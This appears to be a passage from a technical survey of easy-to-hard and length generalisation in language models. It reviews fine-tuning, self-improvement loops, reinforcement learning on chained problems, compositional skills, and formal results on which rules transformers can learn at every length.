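Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their model-based measure of difficulty and partly to their finer divisions. Their ten bands allow tests across wider gaps in difficulty than a split into easy and hard. This second explanation fits the decline that Hase and colleagues saw with third-grade examples. The difficulty measure can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with a model-based one.

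The choice of baseline probably matters at least as much. Suppose a model solves 60% of hard questions before fine-tuning, 62% after training on easy ones and 62.5% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered 80% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of two percentage points, which looks like weak generalisation. Kordi and colleagues leave out results for models trained and tested on the same difficulty band, because the questions would be identical, so they have no direct figure for what training on hard data could have achieved.

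The studies also started from different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues used a version of Llama-2 that had only been pretrained. On the full GSM8K, it scored 4.8% when the prompt merely asked for step-by-step reasoning and 56.2% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so this jump supports their view that the examples bring out what it already knows. Easy examples could plausibly do this almost as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues used models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. Such models have less hidden ability left to bring out, and more training on a narrow set of questions may damage what they can already do.

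Hase and colleagues argue that their examples taught more than the format of the answer. On the college questions and the trivia, accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same. They did not run this check on GSM8K, where it matters most because of the jump from 4.8%.

The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Easy examples can help a pretrained model apply what it knows to hard questions, but there is much less evidence that fine-tuning on easy examples gives it new abilities for answering those questions.

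### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on, its own answers could be its next training data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small transformers of 14 million parameters, trained from scratch.

To teach a network addition with the digits written in reverse, the researchers first trained it on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, and the researchers added these answers to the training data without checking them. After more training, the network answered sums of 18-digit numbers, and the cycle continued without anyone supplying correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits.

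| Task | Hardest problems with correct answers supplied | Hardest problems solved reliably | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

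Reversed addition is easier because the network writes the units first, so it can work out each digit of the answer from two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts in the units column.

The procedure failed on the harder tasks unless the researchers filtered the network's answers. Training on wrong answers to n-digit problems made the network worse at problems with n + 1 digits, which produced more wrong answers for the next round. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Without a filter, accuracy at multiplying two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

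Both of their filters work without the correct answers. On problems of unfamiliar length, most wrong answers are too short, often because the network has skipped a step, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. The agreement filter compares the answers of several networks that started from different random parameters. For multiplication, the researchers trained five networks and kept an answer only if at least four gave it. The networks averaged 31% accuracy on products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. In the mazes, the agreement filter worked about as well as a program that checked whether each path was valid.

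A few errors did not always lead to many more. When the researchers deliberately added errors, the network tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Errors like the network's own, such as a dropped digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random answers. Over time, the network also became less likely to correct its earlier mistakes, but it could still go on to solve longer problems.

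After more rounds, the networks could handle larger increases in length. Adding several lengths at once let them reach products of two ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters progressed even faster on reversed addition. But the schedule that added several lengths at once chose them by testing where the network was more than 99% accurate, which requires the correct answers that the method is supposed to work without.

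A network that adds 100-digit numbers after this training has practised on nearly every length between 16 and 100 digits, generalising by about one digit at a time. The experimenters supplied the problems in order of difficulty, and the network had to be partly successful at each new level before it could improve. It did not have this partial success when multiplying without written steps, so self-improvement was not feasible there. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary mathematics problems, because it depends on a careful schedule of difficulty and, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet settled how to define difficulty for them.

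## Does reinforcement learning on short problems carry over to longer ones?

Like self-improvement, reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains a model on its own attempts, but a program marks those attempts against known answers. In several experiments since 2025, this training on short problems improved accuracy on longer ones, and in some cases fine-tuning on the same short problems did not. Most of the successful runs used short problems that already had several linked parts.

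Reinforcement learning might generalise better than fine-tuning because the model finds its own steps. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce solutions in a form that somebody else chose. Reinforcement learning rewards any steps that reach the right answer, so the model can settle on a method that it carries out reliably. But because the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that works on every short problem, such as the counting method for parity, gets the same reward as a general method.

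Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i earns a reward r_i, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the standard version, the attempt's score is:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same score, including a mistaken step that didn't make the final answer wrong.

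If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none of their rewards differs from the mean and the model learns nothing. If a model solves long problems once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no right answer, so most of the training effort is wasted. The model also learns nothing from very easy problems, where every attempt succeeds, so the useful training problems are those it solves only some of the time.

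### Chains of school problems

One way to get such problems is to join short ones. In *h1*, Sumeet Motwani, Alesia Ivanova and colleagues chained GSM8K problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much. She has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she needs another $5. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year, and the program checks only this final answer.

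Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 35.1% of chains of two, compared with the 68.5% that independent errors would predict. Motwani and colleagues describe the shortfall with an extra term:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that the first j answers are all correct, and p is the chance of solving a single problem presented alone. The new term, σ_j, stands for whatever else the model needs at position j, such as keeping track of earlier answers. It equals 1 for the first problem. For the second, these figures give 35.1 / 68.5, or about 0.51.

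The researchers trained the model in stages, starting with single problems and adding one problem to the chain at each stage, up to five. They compared this curriculum with other training runs that used the same amount of computation:

| Problems in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
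| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on those problems but barely helped it with chains. By the formula above, σ₂ stayed at about 0.49 after this training, while the full curriculum raised it to 0.79. The model therefore learned something from training on chains that it did not learn from single problems.

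The curriculum also helped on chains longer than any in training, though accuracy on them stayed low. After training on chains of up to two, the model solved 28.6% of chains of three, up from 20.1%. Dividing accuracy on chains of three by accuracy on chains of two roughly estimates how often the model solved the third problem after getting the first two right. This estimate fell from 57% to 51% after training, so the whole gain seems to have come from the first two problems. It rose to 67% only once the training included chains of three. The result for chains of four is more encouraging, with the same estimate for the fourth problem rising from 33% to 41% after training on chains of up to three.

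Chains of five were probably too hard to start with, because the model so rarely earned a reward. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at the full length. With a curriculum, it grows only in proportion to length, provided that the model masters each stage before moving on, but the real model did not come close to mastering chains of two. The theory also doesn't explain why mixing the lengths made the model much worse than before training. A lack of rewards would have left its performance unchanged, so something else probably went wrong in that run.

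The training also carried over to competition problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after training on ordinary GSM8K problems. On the 30-question 2024 AIME, accuracy averaged over 32 attempts rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 questions to about three, compared with 6.9% after ordinary GSM8K training. The model's score on generated logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but its score on geometry puzzles fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

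Motwani and colleagues tested whether the reward had taught the model a new ability or had only made it more likely to give right answers that it already gave occasionally. They allowed 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight problems and counted a chain as solved if any attempt was right. The curriculum model stayed well ahead of the original model. If the original model had already had the ability and used it only rarely, it would have caught up over that many attempts.

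### From two linked problems to three

Reinforcement learning also runs out of useful problems as the model improves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 MATH problems. The share of problems it solved on every attempt rose from almost nothing to more than half within 50 training steps, then settled at around three quarters. To address this, they linked the problems in pairs.

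For example, one problem asks for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the new prompt, the researchers call this sum X, replace the number 1 in a second problem with Y, and state that Y is 6 less than X. The model therefore has to solve the first problem to finish the second. The researchers made about 199,000 such pairs from the 12,000 original problems.

They then tested the models on linked sets of three problems:

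| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this gain may come from the model getting used to the odd wording of linked problems, but that can't explain all of it, because the 4-billion-parameter model also improved on ordinary competition problems, from 23.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 AIME. With a curriculum that moved from single problems to pairs and then to sets of three, it reached 37.9%.

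Two control experiments suggest that the benefit comes from the model having to work out the first answer and use it. When the researchers put the same problems side by side in one prompt without linking them, the model averaged 24.8% over six benchmarks, below the 28.1% from ordinary training. When they linked the problems but supplied the first answer, it averaged 28.0%. With an equal number of properly linked pairs, it averaged 30.3%.

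This also suggests how a reward for the final answer can improve the steps before it. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for the first problem. Checking the final answer to a linked problem therefore also checks most of the intermediate steps.

### Countdown, where the model has to search

In a chain, the prompt lays out the order of the work. The number game Countdown gives no such guidance. The player combines the given numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on five and six. The table gives pass@32, the share of puzzles solved by at least one of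 32 attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

This measure is generous because 31 wrong attempts are not penalised. The smallest model soon produced most of the possible patterns for five numbers at least once, but it took much longer to use them reliably.

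The form of the solution mattered as well as how many numbers it contained. Park and colleagues measured how often four-number expressions whose main operation is division were correct when the model used them. For the smallest model, 88% were correct with two numbers on each side of the division, 77% with three on the left and 61% with three on the right. In an expression with three on the right, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), a model writing from left to right has to write "A ÷" before it has built the part in brackets. The differences were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 91%, 83% and 80%.

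The researchers also tested compositional generalisation separately from length. They removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built from it, and the smallest model still learned to use these patterns. Before training, the model could write such expressions but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, and through training it learned when to use them.

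### Can reward teach a model to combine separate skills?

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that reward can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers invented 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by reordering or filtering their characters, and gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to problems using these functions while it could see their definitions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. After that, the model had only the names to work from.

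The second stage used reinforcement learning to train some models on single functions and others on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). All the tests used functions absent from this stage. The models trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on single functions, but stayed below 25% on pairs and scored close to zero on deeper nesting. Training on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%.

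The model trained by reward was never shown how to solve a pair of functions, but it scored 64% on new pairs and 27% on three functions. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same training pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions. The reward-trained model's accuracy still fell faster than length alone would explain, since 64% on pairs would imply about 51% on three functions if every function were equally error-prone.

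The skill also carried over to another task. After training on pairs of string functions, a model that had separately learned Countdown's basic operations solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third difficulty level, without training on problems that combined those operations.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar divide with data structures, which programs use to store information. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task adds further operations, such as deleting the first item and inserting a 5. They trained on lengths from 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30, mainly with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

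Rewarding single operations usually improved those operations but did not reliably help with compound tasks, while rewarding compound tasks improved both. The difference was greatest when the model had to split a list into branches and merge the results. A model trained only on the single operations could do them almost perfectly, but its performance on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as length increased. The model trained on the full task did much better, though its performance also declined sharply.

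He and colleagues give a bound that helps explain this:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how well practice on those operations covers the situations that arise in the longer task. Even with ideal coverage, C is at least the number of steps, so with a 1% error rate, the best guarantee for 30 steps is a failure rate of at most 30%. C can be much larger if the longer task creates situations that the practice rarely includes, such as merging two earlier results.

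The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions to the compound tasks, written by a program. Fine-tuned models did well at the training lengths, but their performance fell sharply on longer problems. Reinforcement learning generalised better.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on problems from 40 generators, covering areas such as algebra and geometry. The models became more accurate on moderately harder problems of the same kind, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an 8-sided one, but the gains levelled off as the problems became more complex.

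Combining skills was harder still. One example trains a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, then asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Finding the answer, x² + 1, requires applying the idea of a common divisor to polynomials, not just feeding the answer to one familiar problem into another. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training failed because it never rewarded combining skills. That may be part of the reason, but their own nested functions require a simpler kind of combination.

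A more direct conflict comes from Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Half give a starting value and a list of operations and ask for the result. The other half give the result and ask for the starting value. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps, using solutions that work forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or a mixture of the two. Then they trained it by reward on either short or long problems and tested it on problems with six to nine steps:

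| Solutions used in fine-tuning | Before reward | After reward on 2–5 steps | After reward on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Reinforcement learning on short problems made the models with a single method slightly worse at long ones. The model with both methods improved because it learned which method suited which problem, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute none of that gain to better execution of either method. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had left little to learn. The single-method models already solved almost every short problem of the type that suited their method, and a problem a model always solves provides no useful training signal.

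They also tested composition by linking several of these problems. Reward training on sets of three to five linked problems brought large gains on such sets when fine-tuning had included linked pairs, but none when it had included only unlinked problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

The main set-ups compare as follows:

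| Study | Linked examples in fine-tuning | Problems rewarded | Effect on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Close to zero on three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | About 30% on three functions, 15% on four |
| He and colleagues | None | Single operations | Little or no reliable gain |
| He and colleagues | None | Compound tasks | Clear gains, including at longer lengths |
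| *OMEGA* | None | Separate skills | Limited gains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Sets of three to five | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Pairs | Sets of three to five | Large gains |

Rewarding models for separate skills did not reliably teach them to combine those skills in any of these studies. The results conflict on whether a model must see worked examples of combined problems before reward can help. Much of this conflict may arise because Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could probably solve occasionally, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with sets of three to five. A model with no practice at combining skills may have solved too few of those larger sets to learn from them. Rewarding a model on pairs alone would test this explanation, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not include that in their comparison.

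The Llama model also has more than five times as many parameters as the Qwen one. Its string functions were new, but it had very likely seen one function applied to the output of another in its pretraining code. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a network whose pretraining data is fully known. The network was trained on chains of simple symbol replacements, and reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve new problems that it had previously rarely solved even with many more attempts.

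Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached the opposite conclusion for models that write small programs. In their experiments, the models learned to combine operations through fine-tuning on a few examples that had no shortcut solution. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

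### A method that disappears on harder problems

A model that has learned a sound method through reinforcement learning may still not use it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied this by giving a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asking it to find inputs that produce that output.

In one example, the function replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next, comparing the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the input must be two digits that differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. A model can derive an answer by setting up this condition and solving it, or enumerate by guessing whole strings and checking each one.

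Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems with outputs of four to six digits, each requiring two inputs. On new functions of the same size, the model got about 91% right and derived its answers in 85% of attempts. The harder tests required three to six inputs, used outputs of six to ten digits, or both. A final test used functions whose output differs in length from the input, a type not included in training.

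Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs. On the other three tests, it derived its answers less than half the time, and on the final one its accuracy was 6%. In most failures, the model guessed in long loops until it ran out of space. It had learned a better method, which it had used successfully on short problems.

The remedy was to make half of the training problems one-to-one functions, which have exactly one correct input. An example is reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. On the final test, the share of derived answers then rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results. These gains came even though the one-to-one problems look less like the harder tests, which all ask for several inputs, and are not clearly more difficult.

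The explanation that Pang and Wang propose is that guessing pays less when only one answer is right. They measure the information needed to find an answer as:

D = log(number of candidates / number of correct answers)

There are a million possible six-digit inputs. Deriving one digit leaves a tenth of them, while a wrong guess at the whole input eliminates only one. On short problems with several correct answers, guessing succeeds often enough to earn some reward, but when only one answer is correct it almost never does, so the model is rewarded mainly for derivation. Consistent with this explanation, the model also derived more answers when the researchers gave it less space for reasoning or added restrictions on which digits the input could contain. Adding more many-to-one functions to the training did not help, so greater variety probably doesn't explain why the remedy worked.

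Pang and Wang chose their model to suit the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on problems of the training size. A newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, too quickly for them to study how its method developed. They did not establish whether stronger models lose their method in the same way.

Choosing the right method also did not guarantee correct answers. With three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate than with equal numbers of each. It made more mistakes in applying the method and sometimes gave fewer answers than the prompt asked for. In one case it correctly worked out the first few digits, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

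## How far can results at tested lengths be trusted beyond them?

Pang and Wang's model used a sound method on short problems but often did not use it on longer ones, so a tester who had stopped at the short problems would have seen nothing wrong. For any maximum length an experiment tests, there is a faulty rule that gives right answers up to that length and wrong ones beyond it.

### Two rules that differ at length 11

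Take parity again. Rule A reads the digits from left to right and switches its answer at every 1. Rule B counts all the 1s and looks up the total in a table that covers 0 to 10. For any larger total, it answers "even".

A string of ten digits can't contain more than ten 1s, so the two rules give the same answer to all 2,046 strings of one to ten digits. At length 11 they differ on a single string, the one made up of eleven 1s, which Rule B calls even. On longer strings Rule B goes wrong more often:

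| Length of string | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strings that Rule B gets wrong | 0% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 25% | 48% |

Testing 500 random strings of length 11 would give only a 22% chance of including the one that exposes Rule B. At length 20, a few random strings would probably be enough. But a table with entries up to 1,000 would pass every test on strings of up to 1,000 digits. Rule B is also plausible, since the model Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on parity seemed to use something like it.

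Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* that if the learned rule differs from the true one on even one longer input, a test containing only that input would show complete failure. Any prediction about longer problems therefore needs an assumption about either which long problems will come up or which rules the model is likely to have learned.

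Golowich and colleagues make the first kind of assumption. They prove that a simplified transformer generalises to longer texts when each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier words and the rest is random filler. Most other theorists make the second kind and try to work out which rules a transformer learns easily.

### What a transformer can do at any length

A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted average for every position from the information at that position and earlier ones. A small calculation then updates each position separately. Extra numbers called position codes mark where each token stands, which helps the network represent their order. The same parameters apply at every position, so one network can process inputs of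 many lengths.

Some procedures suit this design at every length. To tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s, the network can average over all the digits and check whether the share of 1s is above half. The design is poorly suited to parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A fixed number of layers can't step through a string of any length one digit at a time, and the average is of little use. Changing one 0 to a 1 always reverses the answer, but it moves the share of 1s by 10 percentage points in a ten-digit string and by only 0.1 in a thousand-digit one.

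In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. RASP-L is a small programming language they defined, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Its programs can't contain loops. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a list.

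For example, a model can copy "a c d b", in which no symbol repeats, by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing whatever comes after it. A short RASP-L program can do this. The method fails on "a b a a b", where "a" is followed sometimes by "b" and sometimes by another "a", so the model has to know its exact position in the string. In the experiments, models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings made up of only two symbols failed on strings longer than those in training. Parity has no short RASP-L program, and models trained on it did no better than guessing on strings five or more digits longer than the training strings.

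The condition about shorter programs rules out shortcuts like Rule B, and whether it holds depends on the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models to add numbers written in the usual order, with labels marking matching digits. After training on random sums, the models failed on 50-digit sums with long chains of carries, which random sums rarely contain. When the researchers made carry chains of every length equally common in training, the models generalised to these sums too.

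The conjecture is informal. It doesn't predict how far beyond the training lengths a model will succeed, and finding the shortest program that fits a set of data is probably intractable.

### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced the conjecture with a theorem. They used C-RASP, a related language whose programs count how many positions so far meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. A program that checks for more a's than b's needs three lines:

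A(i) = number of a's up to position i

B(i) = number of b's up to position i

Answer(i) = true if A(i) > B(i)

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees every input up to length n/2 and chooses a transformer that fits them all perfectly and is close to the simplest possible. If the task has a C-RASP program, this learner gets every input up to length n right once n is large enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how large.

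Huang and colleagues also proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity or copy arbitrary strings. The limit on copying can be seen by splitting a text between two people. To finish a C-RASP computation, the person with the second half needs only a few totals from the person with the first, and the number of digits in a total grows very slowly with the length of the text. But to check that the second half is an exact copy, that person would need the whole first half.

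*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of C-RASP as a predictor. It gives a procedure for deciding which regular languages, patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check one symbol at a time, have C-RASP programs. The researchers trained small transformers on 125 of these patterns, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the patterns with C-RASP programs and collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. Even very similar patterns could differ in whether they had a C-RASP program. For example, results for strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" differed sharply from those for strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

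The main results show the best of up to five successful training runs for each pattern, and the researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the longest test strings. The failures are more convincing because even the best runs failed. The successes are evidence of what training can produce, but a typical run may do worse.

### No general formula for a safe training length

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general method can compute how long the training examples must be, even for tasks that have a C-RASP program.

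Their proof uses the idea of length complexity. Take all the programs of size c or less, and find the shortest input on which each pair of different programs disagrees. The length complexity is the longest of these:

ℓ(c) = max over different programs P and Q of (length of the shortest input on which P and Q disagree)

If ℓ(c), or any upper bound on it, were computable, a learner could check every input up to that length and reject every program that made a mistake, leaving only programs equivalent to the true one. For C-RASP, however, ℓ(c) grows faster than any computable function, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers.

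The proof turns equations into programs. The equation 2 × 3 = 6, for example, becomes this string:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters let a program confirm, just by counting, that every block has as many z's as there are x's. By joining such pieces, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues can turn any polynomial equation into a program that accepts only strings that spell out a solution in whole numbers. If the equation has no such solution, the program rejects every string.

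ℓ(c) can't be computable. If it were, one could find out whether an equation has a solution by computing a length within which its program must differ from one that rejects everything, if the two differ at all, and then trying every string up to that length. But Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations.

This theorem is a worst-case result about a whole class of programs. It rules out a general formula for calculating, from a program's size, a training length that is certain to be enough. Earlier work had found computable limits for simpler classes, and learning to check whether a string has more a's than b's with a one-layer program requires only fairly short strings. A model can also succeed at all lengths even if no one can certify that it does.

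It also assumes that attention can average over an input of any length without rounding away the differences. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, a computable limit does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's. With p = 20, it rejects every string shorter than 1,048,576 symbols, so tests below that length cannot distinguish it from a rule that rejects everything.

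The string that separates those two rules is long but very simple. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) uses this by measuring strings in compressed form, where a million a's have a short description, and obtains limits that grow only polynomially. A random sample would almost never include such a repetitive string, just as it would usually miss the eleven 1s that expose Rule B.

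### A few long examples or many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) proved that if two fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings give the same outputs on every string up to a certain length C, they give the same outputs on all strings.

To see why, we can imagine a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the two networks have disagreed yet. These networks never lose information once it enters their memory, so the machine can stay in its current state or move to a new one, but never return to an earlier one. It can therefore change state at most C times, and if it can't reach a disagreement within C symbols, it never will. Computing parity requires switching back and forth between even and odd, so no network of this kind can do it at every length, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

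Below C, the theorem gives no assurance, however many examples the learner sees. Above C, the result depends on both length complexity and sample complexity, which is the number of training examples the learner needs. For N random training strings of up to K symbols, Henry and colleagues show that the error rate on longer random strings satisfies:

error ≤ B / (N × a(K))

Here B depends on the sizes of the networks and the confidence required. The other term, a(K), is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials, where each trial succeeds with probability 1/s and s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. This chance is a cautious estimate of how often a random string is long enough for the machine to finish changing state.

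Suppose there are two symbols and C is 10, which is far smaller than it would be for a real network. The formula then gives these figures:

| Training length, K | a(K) | Examples needed, compared with K = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 times as many |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.5 times as many |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 times as many |
| 30 | 0.98 | The same |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of examples about 600-fold, so total training text falls about 300-fold. Increasing the length from 20 to 30 reduces the text very little.

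Henry and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained transformers in the ordinary way. One task was to tell whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet had appeared yet. For the same total number of training symbols, training on longer strings could give much better accuracy on test strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, as the theory requires. They give no value of C for any real model, because the constants in their formulas become enormous at ordinary precision.

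### Written steps and labels

A transformer has no built-in loop, but writing out steps gives it one, because it can write down the result of one step and read it back for the next. In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any computer program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it can also learn to do so on problems longer than those in training.

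Using the same kind of idealised learner as Huang and colleagues, they proved that models with ordinary position codes and a fixed alphabet are guaranteed to generalise to every length only on problems in TC⁰, even when the models write out their steps. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel counting and logic can solve. Theorists believe it excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

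Parity is in TC⁰, and written steps in a suitable form can make it learnable. To write out the running parity, as Anil and colleagues' models did, a model has to find the next digit at each step. In the format that Kraus and colleagues propose, the model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare two counts. Small transformers trained on lengths up to 30 did well with this format up to length 60, but failed with a more conventional format.

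A vocabulary that grows with the problem removes the TC⁰ limit. Kraus and colleagues give every position its own label, so a model can find its place by matching labels. Transformers also have difficulty finding the latest value in a long record, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes their persistent errors on such tasks to the lack of a C-RASP program. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the model record changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of values, so it can work out the current value by comparing the number of changes in each direction. They proved that with both devices, their idealised learner can learn to run any computer program at every length.

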